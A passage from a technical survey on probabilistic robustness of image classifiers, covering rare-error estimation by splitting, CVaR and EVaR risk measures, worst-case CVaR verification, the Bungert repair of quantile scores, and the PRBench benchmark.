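4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the new perturbations, until the level reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.1. If 30% of the perturbations have margins of zero or more after eight rounds, the estimated share is $0.1^8\times 0.3 = 3\times10^{-9}$.

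Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found a violation of all 172, usually in about three seconds, while ten billion plain draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the splitting estimates agreed with those from five billion plain draws wherever errors were common enough to compare, though CIFAR-10 needed more random steps in each round.

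Running this on a whole test set takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 steps per copy, each round takes ten million evaluations of the network, so reaching $10^{-9}$ takes close to 100 million for one image. Webb and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 test on ten images. The estimated share can also be too low if the copies never reach a separate pocket of errors, in which case the input may pass when it should fail.

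The smallest share they could measure was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, and they warn that an attacker may still find errors in regions too small for the method to detect. For a linear classifier and a ball in 3,072 dimensions, ignoring even that share would reduce the effective radius from $\epsilon$ to $0.39\epsilon$.

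## Conditional value-at-risk as a test score

The quantile score is hard to minimize because it depends only on the perturbation at the threshold. Losses above the threshold can rise by any amount without changing the score, and lowering them has no effect until one drops below the threshold. Robey and colleagues therefore train on CVaR, the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, and also use it as a test score.

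The quantile score is also non-convex. Suppose there are four equally likely perturbations and $\rho=0.25$. One network has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 8, and another has 0, 0, 8 and 0. Both have a quantile score of 0, because the score ignores the worst of the four perturbations. If a network halfway between them has losses of 0, 0, 4 and 4, its quantile score is 4, which is much worse than either. The CVaR of the three networks is 8, 8 and 4. CVaR is convex, so averaging two sets of losses never gives a score above the average of their two scores. Training a neural network on CVaR is still not a convex problem, because the losses are not convex in the network's weights.

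### The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev

Robey and colleagues compute CVaR with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \min_{\alpha}\Big(\alpha + \frac{\mathbb E[(L-\alpha)_+]}{\rho}\Big).$$

Here $(L-\alpha)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, or zero if it does not. For the ten losses used earlier (seven of 0.1, and one each of 0.5, 2 and 8) and $\rho=0.2$, the formula gives these totals:

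| α | Mean excess over α | Divided by 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |

The minimum is 5, the mean of the two worst losses. Raising $\alpha$ increases the first term at a rate of 1 and reduces the second at a rate of $\mathbb P(L>\alpha)/\rho$. These rates balance when a share $\rho$ of the losses lies above $\alpha$, so the best threshold is the quantile score. Here any $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 attains the minimum, and the two endpoints are the values that the two versions of the quantile definition gave.

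Papers use different conventions for the subscript of CVaR. Robey and colleagues write $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}$ for a tail share of 0.05, while others use the tail share itself as the subscript. The convention is easy to get wrong. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) contains an integral that would average the smallest losses instead of the largest, and *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects it.

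### The tightest convex bound on the quantile

CVaR can't be lower than the quantile score, because it averages losses that are all at least as high. Robey and colleagues cite Nemirovski and Shapiro's stronger result that CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. The ten losses show why, if we use the strict version of the quantile, which is 2 at $\rho=0.2$.

CVaR is exactly 5 here, and no convex score that depends only on the distribution of the loss and is never below the quantile can be lower. Swapping the losses of 2 and 8 between their two perturbations leaves the distribution unchanged, so any such score stays the same. Averaging the two arrangements replaces the 2 and the 8 with two losses of 5, and by convexity this can't raise the score. The quantile of the averaged losses is 5, so their score is at least 5, and so is the score of the original losses.

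Robey and colleagues add that the two scores are equal at $\rho=0$ and $\rho=1$. This conflicts with their definition of the quantile at $\rho=1$, where the quantile is the smallest loss (0.1 in the example) and CVaR is the mean loss (1.12).

With the 0-1 loss, the bound implies that quantile accuracy is at least one minus the mean CVaR. The four inputs in the previous section had error shares of 0%, 0.4%, 3% and 60%. At $\rho=0.05$ their CVaRs are 0, 0.08, 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.42, so quantile accuracy must be at least 58%. The actual value is 75%, because the second and third inputs raise the mean CVaR but still count as correct in quantile accuracy.

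### Training on CVaR

The training algorithm of Robey and colleagues keeps a separate threshold for each image and works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and give each image $j$ a threshold $\alpha_j$.
2. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
3. Compute the slope $g_j = 1 - s_j/\rho$, where $s_j$ is the share of the $M$ losses that are at least $\alpha_j$.
4. Replace $\alpha_j$ with $\alpha_j - \eta_\alpha g_j$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size.
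5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a total of $T$ times, with new perturbations each time.
6. Average the excess losses $(L-\alpha_j)_+$ over the batch, divide by $\rho$, and move the network's weights down the gradient of the result.
7. Continue with the next batch.

Steps 2 to 5 solve the minimization over $\alpha$, which is convex for any network. In step 6, only perturbations with losses above the threshold affect the weights. Robey and colleagues tried up to 20 perturbations and found that more gave better robustness, so they used $M=20$. They set $\eta_\alpha=1$ and found little benefit from more than ten inner steps.

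These settings can fail badly when $\rho$ is small. The paper gives no starting value for the thresholds. If they start at 0, every loss is at least as high as its threshold, and the first step moves the threshold to $1/\rho-1$, which is 19 at $\rho=0.05$ and 99 at $\rho=0.01$. The threshold can then fall by at most 1 per step, so after ten steps it is still at 10 or 90. This is above almost any cross-entropy loss, so the network gets no gradient. A smaller step or a better starting value avoids this, and working implementations presumably use one or the other. But the step in $\alpha$ still grows as $1/\rho$, which may be part of why Robey and colleagues suspected that training was unstable at small $\rho$.

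They also tried values of $\rho$ above 1, which cause a different problem. The slope $g_j$ is then always positive, so the threshold keeps falling. Once it is below every loss, step 6 uses the gradient of the plain average loss, divided by $\rho$. The same happens at $\rho=1$, except that the threshold stops once it is below the losses. For four of the eight values they tried (1, 2, 3 and 4), the method is therefore essentially noise training with 20 draws per image. They don't report which value produced the published accuracy tables, but since larger values tended to do better, I think it is quite possible that the results come from averaging over many draws and not from CVaR.

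With 20 draws and ten inner steps, Robey and colleagues' method computes 200 losses per image before it updates the weights. Their PGD training takes ten gradient steps per image, which needs about as much computation as 30 losses. They nevertheless describe their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training. Reusing the same 20 draws would reduce the method's computation, and sorting their losses would then give the best threshold without any inner steps.

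### Scoring trained classifiers by CVaR

Robey and colleagues also scored the trained networks by CVaR at a tail share of 0.05, averaged over the test images of CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. Their method had the lowest CVaR on all three data sets, by a margin they call significant. This agrees with their ranking by quantile accuracy.

A lead over adversarially trained networks on this score doesn't require much protection against rare perturbations. The results of Rice and colleagues make this clear, because a q-norm limits CVaR by the same factor as it limits the quantile:

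$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L) \le \rho^{-1/q}\,\|L\|_q .$$

At $\rho=0.05$ the factor is 1.35 for $q=10$ and 1.03 for $q=100$. Since CVaR is also at least the mean, their path-sampling estimates, if accurate, put the CVaR of the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network between 0.405 and 0.737, and that of the adversarially trained network between 0.733 and 0.766. The two ranges barely overlap, so noise training almost certainly ranks first, as it does on the mean. The adversarially trained network has a high average loss, and a tail share of 0.05 is too large to make up for that.

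### Estimating CVaR from random draws

To estimate CVaR around one input, a tester draws $n$ perturbations, sorts the losses from largest to smallest, and averages the top $\rho n$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\rho = \frac{1}{\rho n}\sum_{i=1}^{\rho n} L_{(i)} .$$

If $\rho n$ is not a whole number, the last loss in the sum gets partial weight. For example, with 100 draws and $\rho=0.025$, the estimate is the sum of the two largest losses and half of the third largest, divided by 2.5.

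With $M=20$ draws and $\rho=0.05$, the worst 5% of the losses is a single loss, so the estimate is the sample maximum. Any smaller $\rho$ gives the same estimate, because the minimum in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula can't exceed the largest sampled loss. On any one set of draws, training at $\rho=0.01$ therefore minimizes the largest loss over the 20 random perturbations, just as training at $\rho=0.05$ does.

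The estimate is also too low on average. For any fixed $\alpha$, the sample version of the formula is unbiased, but the estimate takes the lowest value over all $\alpha$ for the sample drawn, which lowers its expected value. For the ten losses, the true CVaR at $\rho=0.05$ is 8, since a tenth of all perturbations have that loss. Twenty draws include none of these perturbations 12% of the time, and the expected estimate is 7.25. With 100 draws, the estimate is 8 unless fewer than five draws have a loss of 8, which happens about 2% of the time.

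Averaging over a test set does not remove this bias, because if the estimate for every image is 9% too low, so is the average. The bias is small for a network whose loss hardly varies around each input and larger for one with rare high losses, so using too few draws can bias the comparison toward the less robust network.

Concentration bounds limit how far an estimate is likely to be from the true CVaR. Thomas and Learned-Miller compare their bounds with Brown's from 2007. Their lower bound is always tighter for more than three draws, and their upper bound is tighter in most of their tests. Both tighten at the same rate as Brown's as the number of draws grows.

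For a robustness test, the upper bound is the important one, and it needs many draws. By a standard inequality, with 95% confidence, the true share of losses above any level exceeds the sampled share by at most $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$. With 100 draws this margin is 0.12, so at $\rho=0.05$ the whole tail could consist of the largest possible loss, and an upper bound built this way is no lower than that loss. The bound becomes informative at about 600 draws for $\rho=0.05$ and 15,000 for $\rho=0.01$.

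Cross-entropy makes the problem worse because it has no largest possible value. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) covers unbounded losses, but any such upper bound must assume something about how quickly large losses become rare, and the draws alone can't confirm that assumption. The 0-1 loss avoids this difficulty because its CVaR depends only on the error share. For example, the earlier limit of 2.95% on the error share after 100 draws without an error limits CVaR at $\rho=0.05$ to 0.59.

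### Tails too small to sample

CVaR accounts for the size of the losses in the tail, but it is still insensitive to very rare ones. A region that covers a millionth of the neighborhood and has a loss of 18 adds at most 0.00036 to CVaR at $\rho=0.05$. At $\rho=10^{-6}$, the same region would raise CVaR to at least 18, but it takes around a million draws to sample that region once.

Dimension affects CVaR much as it affects the quantile. Suppose the loss is linear in the perturbation and weights all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image equally. At $\rho=0.05$, the quantile is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean loss and CVaR is 2.06 above it, while the maximum is 96 above it. Even at $\rho=10^{-9}$, CVaR is only about 6.2 standard deviations above the mean. So in high dimensions, CVaR at any practical tail share is close to the quantile and far from the maximum, unless the loss rises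 very steeply or depends on only a few pixels.

The splitting method of Webb and colleagues could estimate CVaR at shares too small for plain random sampling. A tester would use the loss itself as the level, stop when the surviving perturbations represent a share $\rho$ of the neighborhood, and average their losses. This estimate would carry the same risk of missing a separate region of high loss.

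### Entropic value-at-risk

In 2024, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *PRASS*, replaced CVaR with a still higher bound on the quantile, the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR). In terms of the tilted loss $R_t$ from earlier, it is

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho(L) = \inf_{t>0}\Big(R_t(L) + \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{t}\Big).$$

EVaR comes from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the share of perturbations with a loss of at least $a$ by $e^{-ta}\,\mathbb E[e^{tL}]$. EVaR is the smallest $a$ for which this bound, minimized over $t$, is at most $\rho$. This partly answers the complaint that nobody knows how to choose $t$ for the tilted loss, since the user chooses $\rho$ and the formula determines $t$ separately for each input.

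For the ten losses at $\rho=0.2$, the best $t$ is about 0.54 and EVaR is 6.98. That puts it above CVaR, at 5, and below the maximum, at 8, in line with the order that Zhang and colleagues state. They prefer EVaR because it uses the whole distribution of the loss, while CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. The advantage is slight here, because the single loss of 8 supplies 87% of the exponential average and the seven losses of 0.1 together supply 9%. (They also call the minimization convex in $t$. It is convex in $1/t$, which is enough to make it easy.)

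Their training method also searches for a harmful perturbation distribution. It starts with Gaussian noise around each image, adjusts the Gaussian's parameters to raise the average of $e^{tL}$, and trains the network on perturbations from the adjusted distribution. Restricting the search to Gaussians keeps the method from becoming adversarial training, since a search over all distributions on the neighborhood would put all the probability on the worst perturbation.

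The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last column is a certified version of quantile accuracy, a lower bound that holds with very high confidence.

| Training | Clean | PGD | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.05 | Certified, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.58 | 0.03 | 85.73 | 82.34 | 76.84 |
| PGD | 80.32 | 44.49 | 79.24 | 78.97 | 72.08 |
| CVaR at ρ = 0.1 | 90.00 | 0.02 | 84.12 | 82.07 | 79.28 |
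| CVaR at ρ = 0.01 | 88.47 | 1.07 | 81.18 | 78.67 | 74.69 |
| EVaR at ρ = 0.1 | 92.21 | 4.27 | 90.51 | 88.52 | 85.48 |
| EVaR at ρ = 0.01 | 91.99 | 5.09 | 89.95 | 89.07 | 87.90 |

EVaR training has the highest quantile accuracy, by more than six points at $\rho=0.05$. More surprisingly, neither CVaR-trained network beats standard training at $\rho=0.05$ before certification. Robey and colleagues had reported a lead of more than six points there, but they allowed training values of $\rho$ up to 4, while these networks trained at 0.1 and 0.01. CVaR training does beat standard training on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With training at $\rho=0.1$ and a test tail share of 0.05, it scores 59.78%, against 45.30% for standard training and 63.35% for EVaR training.

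These comparisons change both the risk measure and the perturbation distribution, so they don't show how much EVaR contributes. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracies, so it's also unclear whether their networks have a lower CVaR. At least one reported accuracy must be wrong, because on MNIST a network trained at $\rho=0.01$ has a quantile accuracy of 98.95% at a tail share of 0.05 but 98.23% at 0.1, and ignoring more perturbations can't lower the score.

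Training on CVaR or EVaR offers little protection against attacks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) write in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* that it has been hard to keep adversarial robustness competitive with either method. They did not test either method, but the PGD column above supports their claim, with at most 5% for CVaR and EVaR training and 44% for PGD training.

### Verification by worst-case CVaR

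Sampling requires the tester to know the perturbation distribution. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) assumes only the mean and covariance of the inputs. It bounds the largest CVaR over all distributions with that mean and covariance, including heavy-tailed ones.

The method extends earlier verification work by Fazlyab and colleagues. It describes each ReLU unit by quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy, and it writes the safety requirement as a quadratic function of the network's input and output that should not be positive. A solver then looks for a second quadratic function, of the input alone, that is provably never smaller than the first. Since CVaR can't fall when every loss rises, the CVaR of the second function is an upper bound on that of the first. The worst CVaR of a quadratic function over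 the whole family of distributions is the solution of a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. If this worst CVaR is zero or less, the network meets the requirement under every distribution in the family.

Covering so many distributions makes the bound loose. The squared distance of an $n$-dimensional input from its mean, measured in units of the covariance, always averages $n$, and Kishida shows that its worst-case CVaR is $n/\rho$. For an image of 64 pixels and $\rho=0.2$, this is 320, while the CVaR for Gaussian noise is about 80. The region the method must treat as possible is therefore about twice as wide as Gaussian noise would require.

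Kishida tested a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units and a test accuracy of 98% on scanned digits of 8 by 8 pixels. She took the mean and covariance of the images of the digit 6 and looked for a proof at $\rho=0.2$. She then drew inputs from six distributions with that mean and covariance. The margin in the table is the network's score for 6 minus its highest score for any other digit, so a negative margin is an error.

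| Distribution | Mean margin | Correct | Mean of the lowest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 100% | 6.450 |
| Normal | 7.116 | 100% | 4.280 |
| Power law | 7.637 | 97.3% | 3.941 |
| Lognormal | 7.424 | 98.6% | 3.869 |
| Weibull | 7.324 | 98.5% | 3.834 |
| Student's t | 5.841 | 94.3% | -0.092 |

CVaR separates the distributions more clearly than accuracy does. Under Student's t, which has heavy tails, the network is right 94.3% of the time, but its average margin on the worst fifth of inputs is slightly negative.

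That negative value appears to conflict with the guarantee, which should cover every distribution with the given mean and covariance. It is small enough to be sampling error, and the quadratic requirement in the proof differs from the margin in the table. The printed formula for the requirement also swaps the two scores, so it would require the wrong digit to have the higher score. The paper does not discuss the conflict, and I would not treat the experiment as a confirmed certificate.

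This test also differs from the other scores because its random inputs vary over a whole class of digits, whereas Robey and colleagues apply CVaR to the perturbations of one image. The method could also handle perturbations of one image, with the image as the mean and the covariance taken from the noise. For uniform noise of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel, the variance of each pixel is $\epsilon^2/3$ and the covariance between pixels is zero. The main obstacle is the size of the matrix in the semidefinite program, which has one row for every input value and hidden unit, plus one more. The digit network needs 97 rows, while a CIFAR-10 network would need 3,072 for the image alone.

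## A misclassified input that the quantile score forgives

The quantile score and CVaR depend on the perturbed copies of an input, which need not include the input itself. Bungert and colleagues show that a classifier can therefore misclassify an input and still have a quantile loss of zero on it.

Their example has two data points, one red and one blue, and a classifier that divides the plane into a red region and a blue region. The boundary runs between the points, except that a thin red spike extends across the gap and covers the blue point. The classifier labels the blue point red, but nearly all perturbations of that point land outside the spike, where the classifier is right. If the spike fills at most a share $\rho$ of the neighborhood, the blue point's quantile score under the 0-1 loss is 0. The red point's score is also 0, so the classifier scores the same as one that has no spike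 and classifies both points correctly.

In the plane, at $\rho=0.01$, a red disc centered on the blue point can have a radius of at most $0.1\epsilon$ if the quantile score is to stay perfect. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $r$ fills a share $(r/\epsilon)^d$ of a ball of radius $\epsilon$. With the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, a classifier could be wrong on every change smaller than $0.998\epsilon$ and still get a perfect quantile score, because more than 99% of the volume lies in the shell outside that radius. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out such a region, though a trained network is very unlikely to have one.

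Adversarial loss always reflects the error because zero perturbation is permitted, so the largest loss in the neighborhood is at least the loss on the input itself. Scores based on random perturbations have no such lower bound. Even the essential supremum, which ignores single points under uniform noise, is 0 if the red region shrinks to the blue point alone. CVaR is more sensitive to the error than the quantile score is. If the spike fills 0.5% of the neighborhood, CVaR at $\rho=0.01$ is 0.5, while the quantile score is 0.

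### Counting the input itself

Bungert and colleagues repair the score by taking the larger of the ordinary loss and the quantile score for each input:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\big\{\ell(h(x),y),\;Q_\rho\big(\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big)\big\}\Big].$$

Under the 0-1 loss, an input fails the repaired test if the classifier misclassifies the input itself or more than a share $\rho$ of its perturbations. The four inputs in the earlier example have error shares of 0%, 0.4%, 3% and 60%. If the classifier also misclassifies the second input itself, quantile accuracy at $\rho=0.01$ is still 50%, but only 25% of the inputs pass the repaired test.

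Write $p(x)$ for the share of perturbations of $x$ that the classifier gets wrong. The repaired risk then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb P\big(h(x)\ne y\big)+\mathbb P\big(h(x)=y \text{ and } p(x)>\rho\big).$$

The first part is the ordinary error. The second counts inputs that the classifier gets right but that have too many bad perturbations around them. Adversarial risk splits the same way, except that one bad perturbation is enough to put a correctly classified input in the second part.

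An input can contribute to the second part only if the decision boundary passes through its neighborhood, so that part measures the amount of data in a strip along the boundary. For a narrow strip, this amount is roughly the strip's width times the boundary's length (surface area in more than two dimensions), weighted by how dense the data are there. Bungert and colleagues prove this for smooth boundaries in the limit of small $\epsilon$. Training on the repaired risk thus resembles ordinary training with a penalty on long boundaries. Bungert and colleagues show that adversarial training has the same form.

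The width of the strip is the effective radius from the earlier discussion of linear classifiers. For uniform noise on a ball in 3,072 dimensions, it is $0.042\epsilon$ at $\rho=0.01$, compared with $\epsilon$ for adversarial training. When $\epsilon$ is small enough for the theorem to apply, both methods penalize the same length, but the quantile penalty is about 24 times weaker. At $\rho=1/2$ and above, the quantile penalty vanishes in the limit.

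### A function of the failure share

The quantile and CVaR under the 0-1 loss belong to a larger family, in which a function $\Psi$ turns each input's failure share $p(x)$ into a loss between 0 and 1. The original risk is $\mathbb E[\Psi(p(x))]$, and the repaired risk assigns a loss of 1 to any input that the classifier gets wrong.

For the quantile, $\Psi(p)$ is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 when $p$ exceeds $\rho$. For CVaR it is $\min(p/\rho,1)$, which rises in a straight line to 1 and then stays flat. This is the smallest concave function that never lies below the step. (A function is concave if the straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph.)

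Concavity makes the second part of the risk behave more like a length. Suppose a correctly classified input has two separate pockets of errors nearby, each with a share of $0.6\rho$. Under the step, the input scores 0 with either pocket alone but 1 with both. Under CVaR, it scores 0.6 with either pocket alone and 1 with both, and the score for both is never more than the sum of the separate scores. CVaR also keeps a boundary penalty at $\rho=1/2$, where the quantile has none. By the same limit formula, the weight of CVaR's penalty in 3,072 dimensions is 0.014 at $\rho=1/2$ and 0.048 at $\rho=0.01$, where the quantile's is 0.042.

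### Whether a best classifier exists

Bungert and colleagues prove that, for any concave, nondecreasing $\Psi$, some classifier attains the lowest possible risk in both the original and the repaired version. This needs proof because, in a sequence of classifiers with lower and lower risk, the boundaries might become more and more jagged without settling into a definite shape.

They illustrate the difficulty with a red and a blue point whose neighborhoods overlap. The overlap fills a share $1.11\rho$ of each neighborhood. If a classifier labels the overlap in stripes, half red and half blue, it misclassifies about $0.56\rho$ of each point's perturbations, so both points have a quantile loss of zero. The stripes can be made arbitrarily fine, and in the limit they become a "soft" classifier that is half red and half blue throughout the overlap.

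Turning this back into an ordinary classifier requires a threshold, such as calling a place red if it is at least half red. The whole overlap then becomes red, and the blue point fails on $1.11\rho$ of its perturbations. Its quantile loss rises to 1, and the mean over the two points rises from 0 to 0.5. Under CVaR, the soft classifier has a loss of 0.56 at both points, while the thresholded classifier has a loss of 1 at the blue point and 0 at the red point, so the mean falls from 0.56 to 0.5.

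Jensen's inequality extends this to every concave $\Psi$. If we threshold a soft classifier, the risk of the resulting classifiers, averaged over all thresholds, is at most the risk of the soft classifier. A best soft classifier always exists, so thresholding it at nearly every level gives a best ordinary classifier.

The example shows only that this method of proof fails for the step. It doesn't rule out a best classifier for the quantile, since a single straight line through the middle of the overlap also gives both points a loss of zero. The journal version of the paper, which Bungert and colleagues published in July 2026, still doesn't settle whether a best classifier always exists. They do prove existence under the step for soft classifiers, including neural networks with bounded weights and continuous activation functions, so the gap has little bearing on practical training.

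Morris and Murray show in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) that minimizers of the repaired quantile risk, if they exist, approach the classifier with the lowest ordinary error at a rate of $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ as the neighborhood size $\epsilon$ shrinks. The theorem gives almost no information for CIFAR-10 images, where the exponent is 1/3074 and halving the bound would require dividing $\epsilon$ by about $10^{925}$.

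### Between adversarial and ordinary risk

As $\rho$ falls to zero, the lowest achievable risk under CVaR approaches the lowest achievable adversarial risk. Bungert and colleagues prove this for both the original and the repaired version, under mild conditions that uniform noise on a ball satisfies. The classifiers that achieve these risks can still differ.

Their counterexample has three points on a line, at 0, 0.9 and 2.7, with $\epsilon=1$. The first two are blue, the third is red, and they carry 40%, 20% and 40% of the data. The neighborhoods of the second and third points overlap, so any classifier must fail on one of them. Failing only on the second gives the lowest possible risk, 20%. A classifier that labels only the third point's neighborhood and the single point 0.9 red achieves this minimum for the repaired risk at $\rho=0$. But an attacker can move the first input from 0 to 0.9,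 where the classifier is wrong, so its adversarial risk is 60%.

Random noise around the first input has probability zero of landing exactly on 0.9, so neither version of the score reflects the danger. Bungert and colleagues suggest drawing half the perturbed inputs uniformly and half from data points in the neighborhood. Under that distribution, if the best classifiers converge as $\rho$ falls, their limit is also best against attacks, up to changes that affect no data and no perturbations.

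At the other end, they let $\rho$ grow past 1, where it is no longer a share and $\Psi$ is $p/\rho$. As $\rho$ grows, the penalty in the repaired risk goes to zero, leaving the ordinary error. But the original risk goes to zero for every classifier, and no value of $\rho$ turns it into the ordinary error. They conclude that the original risk does not interpolate between adversarial and ordinary risk, contrary to earlier claims.

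That is correct for ordinary risk, the error on unperturbed inputs. However, the original CVaR still ranges from the essential supremum to the average loss under noise, so it suffices for a tester who wants a scale between random noise and the worst case.

### The repair in trained networks

Bungert and colleagues trained networks with the original and the repaired CVaR objective on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept the algorithm of Robey and colleagues, with 20 perturbations per image and five threshold steps, but added a comparison of each image's estimated CVaR with its clean loss. Training follows the gradient of the larger one. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, averaged over three runs, and its last column is quantile accuracy at a tail share of 0.01.

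| Training ρ | Objective | Clean | Random noise | PGD | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | original | 81.73 | 79.16 | 0.24 | 69.96 |
| 0.01 | repaired | 80.65 | 78.13 | 0.15 | 68.80 |
| 0.1 | original | 88.28 | 85.61 | 0.19 | 78.28 |
| 0.1 | repaired | 88.15 | 85.96 | 0.14 | 78.81 |
| 0.3 | original | 89.97 | 88.62 | 7.20 | 80.87 |
| 0.3 | repaired | 90.43 | 88.70 | 11.80 | 80.93 |
| 0.5 | original | 90.74 | 88.94 | 1.99 | 81.57 |
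| 0.5 | repaired | 91.51 | 88.94 | 1.93 | 81.21 |

The repair has no consistent effect. It raises clean accuracy at the two larger values of $\rho$ and lowers it at the two smaller ones, and quantile accuracy also rises in some cases and falls in others. On MNIST, the two objectives differ by at most 0.7 points in quantile accuracy at this tail share. Accuracy under PGD changes erratically between neighboring values of $\rho$, which suggests that results vary a lot from run to run, though the table reports no spread.

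The rows for the original objective may help explain why the network of Robey and colleagues reached 88.55% in the last column, seven points above the best network here. Quantile accuracy rises steadily with the training value of $\rho$, and Bungert and colleagues tried no value above 0.5. This fits the earlier suspicion that Robey and colleagues used a value of 1 or more. Other training details may also have contributed to the gap, since Bungert and colleagues chose among their networks by clean validation accuracy.

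The paper tests whether trained networks make errors like the one at the blue point. It takes all the CIFAR-10 images that a network got wrong, from both the training and test sets, draws 100 perturbations of each, and counts how many the network classifies correctly. The count was zero for the vast majority of these images, but for the rest it could be very close to 100. The paper presents the counts only as histograms, so it gives no figure for how common such images are.

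A high count can occur without a spike. If a nearly flat boundary passes just beside a misclassified image, almost half of the image's perturbations will be classified correctly. The quantile score at $\rho=0.01$ counts the image as correct only if at least 99 of the 100 perturbations are classified correctly, which requires the boundary to curve sharply around the image. The histograms therefore include many images that the quantile score still counts as errors.

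Networks trained on the repaired objective also had such images. Bungert and colleagues found no strong evidence that there were fewer of them, and attribute this to estimating CVaR from a small sample. Another likely reason is that the added comparison leaves the training step unchanged on most images. At $\rho=0.05$ or below, the estimated CVaR is at least the largest of the 20 sampled losses, so the clean loss replaces it only when it exceeds all 20.

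The theoretical guarantee is also narrow. The proposition in the 2024 version of the paper covers only $\rho=0$ and excludes only errors surrounded by correct predictions with probability one. The three-point example satisfies the proposition, because its classifier gets the point at 0.9 wrong but only 90% of that point's perturbations right. This classifier still has the lowest possible repaired risk, since the other 10% of perturbations already make the point fail and correcting the point would not lower the risk.

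### A test score and a training objective

For a test score, the flaw is easy to fix. The tester also runs the classifier on each unperturbed image and counts the image as passed only if that prediction is right too. Published results without this check are still close to correct if clean accuracy is high, because every forgiven error is also a clean error. On MNIST, clean errors make up less than 1% of images for all the networks of Bungert and colleagues.

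On CIFAR-10 the bound is looser but still useful for checking the main result of Robey and colleagues. Their network led DALE by 5.65 points at $\rho=0.01$ and misclassified 6.18% of clean images. Even if the quantile test had counted every one of those images as correct, the corrected score would be only about half a point below DALE's uncorrected one. The histograms make anything near that extreme implausible, so the ranking almost certainly holds.

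Whether a tester should apply the check depends on the inputs the classifier will receive in use. A medical scan already contains scanner noise, so the one in the test set is just one of many scans the same patient could have produced. If the classifier gets nearly all the others right, an error on that one is a small problem. If users will submit the test images themselves, or equally clean ones, the error counts in full.

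The flaw is more serious in principle for a training objective, because a flexible enough learner could satisfy the objective exactly and still get training images wrong. The repaired risk rules this out when the noise is uniform and there are finitely many data points, with no two at the same place having different labels. Changing the classifier's output only at a forgiven point would lower the risk without affecting any other input, so a classifier that minimizes the risk has no forgiven errors.

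The networks trained so far show no sign of misclassifying many clean images while classifying most of their noisy copies correctly. If they did, clean accuracy would tend to fall below accuracy on noisy copies. In the experiments of Bungert and colleagues, clean accuracy was higher for every network trained on the original objective, by 0.05 to 2.7 percentage points.

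## PRBench: 229 trained models compared

Most comparisons of scores and training methods so far cover a handful of networks, and each research group chose its own measures. PRBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang of the EVaR method), applies one set of measures to 229 networks and publishes a leaderboard. It covers seven image collections, ten network architectures and 13 training methods. Its main conclusion, which contradicts the 2022 results of Robey and colleagues, is that adversarial training protects better against random noise than the methods designed for noise. There may therefore be little practical need for those methods, though Zhang and colleagues call this a bold hypothesis.

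### What the benchmark measures

Both of the benchmark's scores for random perturbations use the 0-1 loss, and both leave out every test image that the network misclassifies before any noise is added. If $C$ is the set of remaining images and $p(x)$ is the share of perturbations of $x$ that the network gets wrong, the basic score is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\big(1-p(x)\big).$$

This is one minus the average loss over $C$, so it belongs at the average end of the scale. The other score is quantile accuracy over $C$, at tail shares of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Zhang and colleagues estimate both scores from 100 draws per image, which makes the test at 0.01 somewhat too lenient, as it was in 2022. PRBench uses CVaR and EVaR only as training objectives, and doesn't use the q-norm or the tilted loss.

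The noise changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, 0.08, 0.1 or 0.12. On MNIST, the limits range from 0.3 to 0.45. Outside MNIST, the networks trained on perturbations of at most 8/255, so the three larger limits test them on noise beyond their training range. PRBench computes quantile accuracy only with uniform noise at the smallest limit. It computes the basic score with Gaussian and Laplace noise as well. To measure performance under attack, it uses PGD with 10 and with 20 steps, the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

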